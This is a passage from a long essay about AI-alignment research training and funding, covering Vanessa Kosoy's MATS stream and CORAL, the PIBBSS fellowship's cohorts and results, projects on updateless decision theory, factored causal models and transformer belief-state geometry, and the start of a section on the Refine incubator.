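The prize received one entry, which the judges thought too weak to win. Few people know the agenda well enough to prove something hard about it, and others would have had to spend months learning it with no pay and no promise of help. These were probably bigger obstacles than the amount of money. A month after the deadline, Kosoy was recruiting for MATS.

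### The MATS stream

Kosoy advertised her stream on 31 October 2023. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, ideal applicants had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into a rigorous problem, and could fill gaps in their knowledge by reading the literature. They knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis, and could explain mathematics in a crisp academic style. Applicants solved a set of mathematical problems as part of the application.

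Infra-Bayesianism uses topology and functional analysis because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is usually an infinite set of probability distributions, and an agent that plans for the worst case needs some guarantee that a worst case exists. The page also referred applicants to a post called *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, so they could read objections to the agenda before committing to it.

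Kosoy met her fellows as a group by video for an hour a week, a third of the time Demski offers his. Between meetings she answered their Slack messages, usually within a day or two, and gave detailed feedback on their drafts. Written comments suit mathematics better than most subjects because a reader can point to the line where a proof fails, but fellows have to write something down before they can get them.

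She also lectured to the winter cohort and put the recordings on YouTube in October 2024. They complement her reading list but leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism (her theory of agents that are part of the physical world) and her work on metacognitive agents (which reason about their own reasoning). Gergely Szűcs, a mathematician who had worked with Kosoy for two years, taught some of the groundwork to people with less training. His *Learning Theory Online Course* ran for six weeks at four hours a week and required roughly the mathematics of an undergraduate degree.

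*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, a plan that Kosoy published in February 2025, is the best guide to what her fellows produced. It cites five projects by her former MATS scholars as examples of the right level of difficulty. A typical project would explain an existing idea from the agenda more fully or more rigorously in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, possibly with proofs of some basic results that later work would need. Such posts are useful because few outsiders can follow the agenda, but they fall well short of the hard new theorem that the ALTER prize required, and a fellow who finished one would not yet have been ready to work without guidance.

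### CORAL and the search for a third researcher

For 2025, Kosoy planned a programme that she would run herself. She would again have used a mathematics test to select participants, taking two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, for three months from the end of May. They would have received a stipend, chosen projects from her list, joined weekly video calls and attended a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Outstanding participants would have become prime candidates for further grants or research jobs. She could not fund the programme that year, so she cancelled it and suggested that people apply to PIBBSS, where she later mentored one fellow, Matthias Mayer.

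By July 2025 Kosoy's group had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and ALTER provided only some administrative support. ALTER (2025) also reported that Szűcs had left to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment. Only Kosoy and Appel remained. Appel presented a paper that year at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, and Kosoy had one due to appear in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Kosoy is also a doctoral student at the Technion, and describes her PhD research and her CORAL research as "one and the same".

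Kosoy posted a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, on Manifund, a website where donors can support projects directly. She asked for enough to hire and train a third researcher, covering about a year's salary, overheads and conference travel, but received no donations. The request is undated, but it was online by March 2026, and she probably wrote it after Szűcs left, since it names only her and Appel as the team.

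The group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. Some of it went to Kosoy personally. She thought the new project might fail because she couldn't find a suitable person, because the person she hired wasn't skilled enough, or because the research direction was poor. More money would help with the search but would not remove any of these risks.

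In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), evaluators recommended $140,000 for CORAL, though it is unclear whether that came before or after the Manifund request. By mid-2026, Kosoy and her team had funding from ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027. ALTER, which still pays her salary out of that money, reported progress in the research but did not say whether CORAL had hired anyone.

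## The PIBBSS fellowship for scientists from other fields

PIBBSS looks for people who have spent years in other fields, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics or law, and pays them to spend about three months applying what they know to AI safety, usually with an AI safety mentor. In 2025, when Vanessa Kosoy could not fund a training programme of her own, she suggested that people apply to PIBBSS, although she had wanted applicants who already knew the mathematics her agenda needs.

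Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

### The argument for recruiting outsiders

The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so experimenters study today's models instead, and theorists study idealised agents. Brains, ant colonies and economies already exist and solve problems with limited time, energy and information, and scientists have measured and modelled them for decades. In its 2024 call for applicants, PIBBSS described its work as a bet that parallels between natural and artificial systems can explain important parts of the alignment problem.

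Alignment researchers already borrow from these sciences, and human evolution is a standard example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who want food, company and sex, and who use contraception. Training a system towards one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues another. An evolutionary biologist may know when selection tends to produce animals whose wants closely match what it favours, which is more useful than the example alone.

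In its reflections on the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS added that outsiders can question how alignment researchers describe the problem. It also argued that few people will do this work unprompted, because a biologist and an alignment researcher must each learn a lot before they can have a useful conversation. The organisers said they were sceptical of combining disciplines for its own sake and wanted a specific reason for each combination.

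The argument fails if natural and artificial systems differ in the respects that matter. Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary, and the variants that reproduce more become common. Training usually changes a single network in small steps, each calculated to reduce its errors. A biologist who wants to apply a theorem about how mutations spread has to say what in the network corresponds to the population, and there may be no good answer.

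*The space of systems and the space of maps*, an essay that draws on Ammann's ideas among others, treats theories as maps that cover only some kinds of system. Because nobody knows where among all possible systems a dangerous AI would fall, the essay recommends looking for maps that cover as many kinds as possible. But a theory broad enough to cover cells, markets and neural networks may explain very little about any of them.

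The 2022 cohort gives some evidence of where borrowing ideas from other fields works. Nine of its 18 projects dealt with general questions about agency, complex systems or minds, and PIBBSS judged that roughly half of these gained momentum. Researchers in decision theory, information theory and cognitive science already ask similar questions in similar terms, so these fellows mainly needed guidance towards the versions that matter for AI. Another five projects tried to use ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to understand modern machine learning. Mentors were less enthusiastic about these, and the successful ones were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

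This is partly good news for theorists, but general questions may also look easier because no measurement can show that a fellow has misapplied an idea from their own field. The organisers acknowledged that any benefit from the general projects would be mostly indirect.

Neuroscience has transferred better than evolutionary theory, perhaps because both brains and networks have many units whose activity researchers can record. In 2023 Nischal Mainali used geometric methods from neuroscience to study language models, and his mentor, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, thought the findings important for interpretability. But one fellow from that year reported that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over directly and that some may yield nothing useful. Adam Shai, the neuroscientist whose work on prediction and fractals is described above, took part in the longer affiliate programme.

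### From application to project

In 2022, PIBBSS received 121 applications, asked about 60 applicants to complete a piece of work and interviewed about 40. Twenty people, about one in six applicants, accepted places. The organisers had outside help evaluating applications in 2023, and the researcher Gavin Leech has said he volunteered on the admissions team.

For the winter 2026–27 fellowship in Cape Town, PIBBSS asked for a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, optionally, samples of work. Applicants don't need a project when they apply. Those who pass that stage go through three rounds of interviews, in which they discuss their interests, develop a project proposal and find a mentor. Applications closed on 20 July 2026, and the organisers promised decisions by mid-September.

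MATS applicants choose among streams whose subjects the mentors have already set. An ecologist new to AI safety could hardly choose well, so PIBBSS helps work out which problem the ecologist's knowledge might bear on and who could supervise the work. The organisers therefore need good judgement in many subjects. Ryan Kidd, commenting on a PIBBSS funding request, said he had not examined the programme's selection process but wasn't confident it was as good as it could be, given how hard MATS finds selection. He urged PIBBSS to publish how it chooses applicants and research directions so that others could criticise its methods.

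Mentors have included Abram Demski and John Wentworth. In 2023 most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A handful of fellows that year had no mentor because the organisers trusted them to work independently.

### The three months

The 2022 fellows joined a six-week reading group on AI risk before the fellowship started. Of the 20, six had almost no previous contact with the subject, ten knew of it but had not taken part in technical discussions, and four had taken part in them. A retreat near Oxford then introduced the fellows to information theory, the mathematics of reinforcement learning and the main arguments about AI risk, and included sessions on how to tell a sound analogy from a misleading one. Near the end of the fellowship, they met again outside Prague to present their work and practise a method for resolving disagreements, in which two people look for the claim that would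 change both their minds.

Fellows in 2022 mostly worked from wherever they were, with weekly check-ins and the option of a shared office in Prague. The next year, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić brought everyone to Prague for the last six weeks, and they reported in *Retrospective* that this had clearly helped both the research and fellows' motivation.

They also introduced three written reports, due at the start, middle and end. In each, fellows set out their goal, plan and progress, and how the work might eventually reduce risks from AI. Fellows also wrote a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and explained why. This suits theory better than a measurable target does, because a fellow can describe how a definition might prove useless long before anyone could test it. Fellows presented their projects at a closing symposium, which about 170 people attended.

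### Six cohorts

The organisers have changed the format almost every year. PIBBSS said in its call for the 2025 fellowship that it had supported around 50 fellows, and in mid-2026 it counted more than 73 alumni. If the later figure excludes the cohort that was in London at the time, about 23 people took part in 2025.

| Cohort | Size | When and where | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 fellows, 14 mentors | 12 weeks, mostly remote; optional office in Prague | First fellowship |
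| Summer 2023 | 18 fellows, 11 mentors | Three months, the second half in Prague | Project reports, symposium |
| Summer 2024 | 12 listed projects, at least 9 mentors | Three months in London | Full-length residency, dedicated programme director |
| Summer 2025 | About 23 fellows (inferred) | June to September | Separate track on cooperation between AI systems |
| Summer 2026 | No figure in the call | June to September, London | Stipend of $4,000 a month |
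| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 fellows planned | November to February, Cape Town | First winter fellowship, first in the southern hemisphere |

About five of the 2022 fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience or cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The 2023 cohort leaned towards research on natural and biological systems, and the 2024 cohort worked more with current machine-learning systems. Shaun Raviv, a journalist in the 2024 cohort, spent the summer learning about AI safety so that he could write about it.

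The fellows have also become more senior. People with little research experience struggled in 2022, and the organisers decided to admit fewer of them. By 2023 the average fellow had about three more years of research experience, and a typical one was finishing a doctorate or held a postdoctoral post. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined in 2024. More senior fellows need less teaching in how to do research but are more likely to have other commitments.

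In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, where fellows liked working near other people in the field. The organisers dropped the closing retreat to save money, and PIBBSS later said it had underestimated the value of a proper ending. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, the cooperation track, which the foundation supports, covers the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

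The fellowship's funding has varied a good deal. PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 in April 2025. At that rate, 20 fellows would account for about $600,000 of the total, before staff costs.

### What the organisers and mentors thought of the results

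In 2022 the organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. They thought that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk, and that 12 would have done something quite different without the fellowship. They based this last estimate mainly on the fact that many fellows had known little or nothing about alignment before.

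That is a reasonable guess, but people who apply to an AI safety fellowship are already interested in the field, and some would have found another way into it. PIBBSS interviewed about 20 people that year who did not take part. Following their careers would have given a comparison, though an imperfect one because the organisers preferred the people they accepted. Ammann and Nešić thought they had done better in 2023 at bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI risk, but they gave no number.

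Mentors have mostly been satisfied. Ten of the 14 answered the 2022 survey, and eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was better. Those eight are more than half of all the mentors, even if the four who didn't reply were disappointed. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to mentor again. One described a fellow's work as a 70th-percentile paper in interpretability, which is respectable for someone new to the subject.

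These ratings show that the work seemed worthwhile to the people closest to it. Mentors are better placed than anyone to judge a project, but they had agreed to supervise it and often had an interest in the question. In 2022 they said they had benefited most from new perspectives on their own ideas, followed by contact with other researchers and progress on the project, all of which a fellow can provide without finishing the work.

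The main failure that PIBBSS admitted in 2022 was that too little of its research had reached a form others could read, though the organisers were fairly happy with the progress. One reader asked why they had not linked to the projects they praised most. They replied that one team had posted its work and some fellows had submitted papers, while others were still working, were checking whether publication might be harmful, or had done the research mainly to inform their mentors. A project that began in 2022, on how a learning system can motivate itself to explore, appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024.

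The organisers partly blamed academic incentives. Fellows who want university jobs gain more from papers than from forum posts, so they may not share half-finished ideas while other researchers could still help improve them. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers in this community mostly err by publishing too little in ordinary academic venues. Fellows could address both complaints by posting early drafts and submitting the finished papers later, but three months is rarely enough time.

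PIBBSS also failed to attract many theoretical social scientists, such as legal and political theorists, in 2022, and social systems remained a minority interest in 2023. The gap is probably a loss, and it is awkward for an organisation with "social systems" in its original name. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who joined in 2023, wrote one of the fellowship's best-known papers, on using liability law to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create.

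### Martín Soto and decisions that ignore new information

Martín Soto, a 2023 fellow whom Demski mentored, looked for an algorithm that would extend updateless decision theory to mathematical knowledge. The theory is meant to keep an agent from wanting different things at different times, like a person who sets an early alarm at night and keeps pressing snooze in the morning. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction on LessWrong, calls this problem dynamic inconsistency.

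A game with a coin shows why ignoring information can pay. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, though, paying looks like throwing away $100. An agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will never reward it. An updateless agent keeps to the plan it would have made before the toss, so it pays.

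Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails and even as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably treat the two as equally likely, which again makes the plan to pay worth $4,950. But the agent could calculate the digit before it acts. Logical updatelessness means keeping to the best plan even then, which requires the agent to disregard something it has proved.

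*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* is an earlier attempt at the problem. It starts from two obstacles, which are finding a workable definition of logical updatelessness and reasoning sensibly about actions the agent will not take. The second is hard because an agent that understands its own program may be able to prove that it will refuse to pay, and in ordinary logic anything follows from the false assumption that it pays.

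*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests a shortcut that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs one briefly and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on whatever a longer run finds. In the π game, the brief run assigns equal probabilities to odd and even, so the agent adopts the policy "pay if the digit is odd". It can then calculate as much as it likes, because the policy already determines how it will act on the answer.

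Whether the shortcut works depends on how long the brief run lasts. If the agent has not yet understood the predictor's program, it may doubt that the predictor will reward it. When it puts the chance of an honest reward below 1%, paying looks like a losing policy, since a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth just the $100 it risks. A longer run would let the agent check the program, but by then it might also know the digit. According to the post, the method gives little of the insight expected from a real solution.

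Soto began with a list of properties that a good decision algorithm should have, most of them stated only informally. According to Ammann and Nešić, he found an algorithm with many of them, though it lacked some important ones. He also drew general conclusions about updateless theories and worked out which properties conflict. This is useful because other theorists can stop looking for an algorithm that combines conflicting properties. But the conflicts depend on how Soto made the informal properties precise, and might disappear under different definitions.

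A mentor in the same year's survey described a fellow's related theorem on reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not change how it makes decisions when given the chance. In the coin game, an agent that refuses to pay after tails is unstable, because before the toss it would choose to become one that pays. The fellow had proved that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, and had found exact conditions for a strong form. The organisers did not name the fellow or the mentor.

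Demski gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. This is very high praise, but it is a forecast about Soto's career, not a review of the algorithm. Kidd counted Soto's project among the highlights of PIBBSS, though he admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate this kind of research. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, later argued against settling questions about conflict between advanced AI systems by assuming that such systems will be updateless.

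### Magdalena Wache and causes at different levels

Magdalena Wache, a 2024 fellow, worked on a mathematical account of causation that Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI had been developing. Scientists usually draw causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and colleagues, 2024) says that these graphs work well when the relevant variables are known and all at the same level of abstraction. But an agent has to reason at several levels at once, for example about a company and the people who work there.

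The usual rule for reading a graph of variables can miss an independence, as in this example. The weather affects how much power a heater uses, and an electricity meter shows the total for the heater and a kettle. If the meter reads 3 kilowatts and the kettle is using 2, the heater must be using 1, and knowing the weather adds nothing. The weather and the heater's power use are therefore independent once the meter and the kettle are known, whatever the probabilities. But the graph has an arrow from the weather to the heater, and the rule never counts variables joined by an arrow as independent. It misses this case because it does not use the fact that the total is an exact sum.

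Garrabrant and colleagues start from a list of independent factors instead. Here these could be the weather, the thermostat setting and the kettle. A complete state of the world gives a value to each factor, and a probability distribution fits the model if it is the product of a separate distribution for each one:

P(weather, thermostat, kettle) = P(weather) × P(thermostat) × P(kettle)

Every other quantity is a function of the state. The heater's consumption depends on the weather and the thermostat, and the meter reading depends on all three factors. An exact sum and a vague summary such as "the bill will be high" are also functions of the state, so the model can include both without treating them as separate events.

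A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on. The heater's history is the weather and the thermostat, and the kettle's is the kettle alone. These histories do not overlap, so the two variables are structurally independent. A history can change when something becomes known. Once the meter and kettle readings have fixed the heater's consumption, no factor is needed to determine it, so its history is empty and cannot overlap with the weather's. The model therefore shows that the heater and the weather are independent given the readings, which the graph did not show.

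Structural independence differs from the independence a statistician might find in data. Suppose you toss two fair coins and check whether they match. The chance of a match is one half whatever the first coin shows, so the first coin and the match look unrelated. But the match depends on both coins, so its history overlaps with the first coin's, and the two look independent only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin landed heads 70% of the time, the chance of a match would be 70% after a first head and 30% after a first tail.

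The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution that fits the model. In the simplest case, one direction is easy to prove, because variables that depend on separate independent factors must be independent of each other. For the other direction, Garrabrant and colleagues had to show that whenever the variables' histories overlap, some choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent. This is harder because a variable may depend on a factor only when other factors take particular values.

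The organisers praised Wache for making difficult ideas accessible without losing rigour, and for producing a polished paper quickly. The paper came out in December 2024, three months after the fellowship ended, with Wache as third of six authors. Kosoy later mentored another of the six, Matthias Mayer, at PIBBSS. Wache was probably able to work quickly in large part because Garrabrant's group had already chosen many of the basic ideas. This let Wache concentrate on stating and proving things that a mathematician can check, whereas Soto had to decide what would count as an answer.

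The Dovetail retrospective suggests that most of the projects that lead to papers at PIBBSS and similar programmes have an experimental core. Wache's project had no experimental core, but it led to a paper that Dovetail's own fellows were soon reading together.

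## How much experimental work a theory fellowship should include

In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum it had requested. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that the organisation seemed to be moving from unusual basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake, though it might attract funders, because the field needed a home for strange ideas and PIBBSS was the best candidate. In the comments, PIBBSS's former and current leaders and several others debated how much theorists need experiments.

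### The 2024 exchange

Many researchers hope that moderately capable AI systems will help to align later ones. Kidd argued that if this fails, the field may need ideas that once looked impractical. He expected agent foundations to be most useful if AI progress stalled for years, leaving time for slow research, or if a moratorium halted development while AI systems worked on alignment, because human overseers would then need existing theory to judge the results. One commenter found the moratorium case the most persuasive argument for agent foundations, but thought slow research could wait until people knew they had the time.

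Nora Ammann had stepped down as PIBBSS's leader a few months earlier and remained on its board. She had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. In her view, theory alone gives little guidance about what to work on next, or even whether it is making progress. Theorists who have to predict something about a real system find out whether their abstract ideas are precise enough to be useful. She did not want to reject projects that could not yet make predictions, but thought working out how to make some would be a key source of progress for them.

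Ammann also proposed a rough scale of "idea readiness", based on the levels engineers use to rate new technology. Ideas at levels 5 to 7 have some evidence that outsiders can assess, so they can attract support elsewhere. Ideas at levels 1 to 3 have almost nowhere to develop, and she wanted PIBBSS to bring them up to the middle of the scale.

Lucas Teixeira, who had taken over PIBBSS's research, thought today's neural networks were arguably closer stand-ins for future AI systems than brains or ant colonies. He therefore preferred quick tests on current networks to the usual approach in agent foundations, which starts with philosophy, then moves to mathematics and finally engineering. He did not want to impose this preference on everyone. His preference influenced the choice of affiliates, whom his team supported directly, but a committee and the mentors chose the summer fellows. He also saw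 a case for hosting theorists whose approach he did not share, especially after MIRI had turned to policy.

Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon. Scholl agreed that most work that founds a new field draws on evidence somehow, but he could not imagine these three saying they depended on "immediate feedback loops" with the systems of their day. Teixeira answered that PIBBSS would have admitted them, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances around them. He opposed the view that researchers must do long stretches of philosophy before they look at any evidence.

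Carnot's example supports both sides of the debate over how much experimental work to include. He had working steam engines to think about, but his argument concerned an ideal engine that nobody could build. Today's models can serve alignment theorists as steam engines served Carnot only if they resemble the systems the theorists worry about, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

A mentor who worked on interpretability objected to Kidd's warning and wanted experimenters to make up 10–20% of each cohort, half of them in interpretability. The mentor argued that PIBBSS could admit people with unusual backgrounds whom more selective programmes would miss, and that theorists and experimenters had learned from each other at its retreat. Ammann favoured 10–15% and said she would start to worry above 20%. In a cohort of 20, her range is two or three people and the mentor's is two to four,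 so their upper limits differ by one fellow.

We can infer little about what the theorists should do from the proportion of experimenters. clem_acs, who led the 2024 fellowship, was more enthusiastic about basic research than most people in the field, but still thought such research benefited hugely from close contact with experiments. It is harder to decide whether every theorist should look for an experiment, and how soon. Adam Shai's PIBBSS project on computational mechanics is a useful test because both sides praised it. Kidd listed it among the highlights of PIBBSS's record, and Ammann offered it as a good example of theory maturing through experiment.

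### What the theory predicts about a network

Computational mechanics grew out of physicists' work on chaos and the limits of prediction. Its central idea is that, to predict as well as possible, a predictor must distinguish two pasts if they give different probabilities for anything that could follow, and can otherwise treat them as one.

Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model needs to store more than the probabilities for that token, and an example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows why. A machine emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats the cycle for ever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3.

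Suppose the observer sees 0 and then 1. The 0 was either the fixed 0 or the random digit. If it had been the random digit, another 0 would have followed, so it must have been the fixed 0. The observer now knows that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0.

Suppose instead that the observer sees 1 and then 0. This is equally likely to be the fixed 1 followed by a random 0 or a random 1 followed by the fixed 0. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 0 only a quarter of the time, whereas in the earlier example it is always 0. A predictor that stored only the next digit's probabilities could not distinguish the two examples, so it would make worse predictions one step later.

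The same calculation works for any machine of this kind. Let b(i) be the observer's probability that the machine is in state i, and let T(i, j) be the chance that a machine in state i emits the token just seen and moves to state j. The new probabilities are

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) T(i, k)

Shai and colleagues call the full set of probabilities the belief state. A theorem that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published in 2001 implies that recurrent networks, which carry one running state from token to token, must store at least this much to predict the next token as well as possible. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues could only hypothesize that the same is true of transformers. They expected to find the belief state somewhere in the layers at each position in the text.

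### What the experiment found

The researchers trained transformers on strings from two machines. The first was the three-state machine from the section on MATS, for which an observer's beliefs form a fractal. For each string, they calculated what an ideal observer would believe, then used a fifth of the data to fit a linear regression that estimated this belief from 64 activations in the network's final layer. The regression reproduced the fractal on the rest of the data. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, it placed every point in the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from noise.

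The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored only the probabilities of the next letter would show it too. For this machine, a linear formula converts those probabilities into the belief state, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*.

The second machine is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can reach 36 different belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states inside the network with the distances in the theory. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Distances based only on next-bit predictions gave 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that do not affect the next-bit prediction.

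This whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of every layer. This is consistent with the theory, because the final layer has to supply only the next bit's probabilities, so the network can discard the other distinctions by then.

The experiment also showed that trained networks store the belief states in a linear form, which the theory does not require. Rick Goldstein, a participant in a hackathon that PIBBSS helped to run, chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly, and a linear regression cannot recover the belief states from his network. This finding is therefore about training, and nobody could have deduced it from the theorem.

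### What researchers have shown since

Shai and colleagues used machines with three to five states in the 2024 experiment, which left open whether the theory holds for larger machines, ordinary language models and natural text. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai acknowledged that a machine that generated everything on the internet would have far more states than any network has activations. Networks must therefore compress their beliefs, and at the time he did not know how they do it.

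*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives part of an answer. Suppose the data come from five separate parts, each with three states. A belief about one part takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to one, so separate beliefs about all five take ten. A single belief about every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained network used about ten. Keeping separate beliefs loses no information if the parts are independent, but the parts of a real text usually depend on one another.

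Mateusz Piotrowski, whom Shai mentored, studied how a transformer updates its beliefs. An ideal observer takes in one letter at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the earlier letters in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the transformer's intermediate fractals differ from the ideal observer's but are closely related to them. To predict these shapes, they had to combine the general theory with facts about how transformers are built.

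Balcells and colleagues moved from small networks to six openly available language models. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from a hidden machine and tested whether it formed the right beliefs while reading. They used 40 machines and designed 30 of them, so the models were unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Linear regressions recovered the belief states with an R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then altered the models' activations to match a different belief, and the predictions shifted to fit it. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

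These figures need some caution because Balcells and colleagues selected machines that the models could predict well. For three of the four families of machines, the regressions also did surprisingly well on sequences with almost no structure, so part of a high R² comes from the method. Every belief state contains the next letter's probabilities, and these might explain the shift in predictions. The researchers found a way to change the rest of the belief without changing those probabilities, and could detect the change in later layers, but they could not show that it affected predictions further ahead.

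Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. He had a language model write normal-looking text while he nudged it in one of eight directions, set by the position of a marker that moved round a ring over time. He then trained a small network on the text alone. The best regression recovered beliefs about the marker's position with an R² of 0.49. For a second network, trained on text in which the marker jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbouring position, the R² was 0.41.

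Most of the signal therefore came from clues in the words, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the first network had learned how the marker moved. Jerpelea found clearer evidence in how the network arranged the eight directions. He compared all 2,520 possible orderings around a ring, and the true one fitted the activations best.

Nobody has settled the question for natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such patterns in language models trained on ordinary writing. Without true labels for the hidden states, researchers can find a suggestive shape but can't confirm that it represents a belief.

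### How the work became Simplex

Shai had trained rats on simple tasks as a neuroscientist. He had come across computational mechanics years earlier but had never found a use for it. Paul Riechers had written his doctorate in the group of James Crutchfield, one of the theory's founders. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher who often contacted promising academics, suggested to each of them that computational mechanics might apply to AI. Both at first thought it could not, because the theory is about processes that unfold over time and a transformer keeps no running state. They changed their minds when they began to see the text itself as the process. Sarah Marzen, a physicist who had worked on the theory with Crutchfield, joined them.

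A Lightspeed grant paid for the first stage of the project, and Shai then continued it as a PIBBSS affiliate, according to the forum post that preceded the paper and shares its title, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Riechers, who spent part of the project at MATS, told Filan that being around people who understood machine learning helped him. He gave up the prospect of a tenured post in Spain, and in 2024 he and Shai founded Simplex.

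PIBBSS said in its funding request that it had significantly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments, and it credited Teixeira, a former research engineer. PIBBSS was trying to raise money, and Teixeira is a co-author of the paper, but a theorist could use this kind of help. PIBBSS estimated that supporting an affiliate for six months cost about $50,000.

Early on, Shai wrote on Manifund that Simplex had $30,000 in commitments and was waiting for the Survival and Flourishing Fund to decide on a larger grant. Astera, a research institute, now calls Simplex its largest effort to improve the scientific understanding of intelligence for the sake of safety. Shai and Riechers have also begun to train others, including through their MATS stream. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the fuller paper on Piotrowski's project,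 says that funding during his MATS extension made the project possible.

### Which theorists gain from an early experiment

Experiments clearly helped this theory. They showed that trained networks store beliefs linearly, and that researchers needed to know about transformers' design as well as the theory. They also made the problem of compression concrete enough to study. Ammann said theorists lack this kind of guidance. The benefit so far is scientific, though. Riechers told Filan he hoped the work would help people build safer systems and make better decisions about risk, but it is still some way from a method that does either.

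But the theory already made precise predictions when PIBBSS took it on. The theorem was more than twenty years old, Marzen and Crutchfield had published the three-state machine in 2017, and Riechers had years of practice with the mathematics. Ammann noted that the ideas were "already relatively mature" compared with others that PIBBSS might help. We can therefore learn little from the project about the ideas at levels 1 to 3 that she most wanted to support. The theory's history also partly supports Scholl, since physicists developed it for decades without testing it on neural networks.

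It is also a single success, and people remember it because it worked. Nobody has published a count of the theoretical projects where researchers tried an early experiment and learned nothing from it. In PIBBSS's first cohort, the successful projects on modern machine learning mostly came from fellows who already knew some machine learning. This hints that early experiments may suit theorists who have that knowledge or work beside someone who does.

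The case for early experiments is weaker for a project like Martín Soto's search for an updateless decision algorithm. Experimenters could measure whether today's language models make updateless choices, but he could not learn from the results whether they should. Another decision theorist willing to look for flaws in his definitions would probably have helped him more than a research engineer.

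## Refine, an incubator that ran once

In 2022, two years before Ryan Kidd wrote that alignment needed a home for strange ideas, Adam Shimi tried to provide one. At Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, Shimi led a team that studied how sciences make progress and what this means for alignment. He opened Refine, a three-month paid programme for people who wanted to start their own research agendas. Five people took part, and a few weeks after they finished, Shimi announced that he planned no more cohorts.

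### The gap Shimi saw

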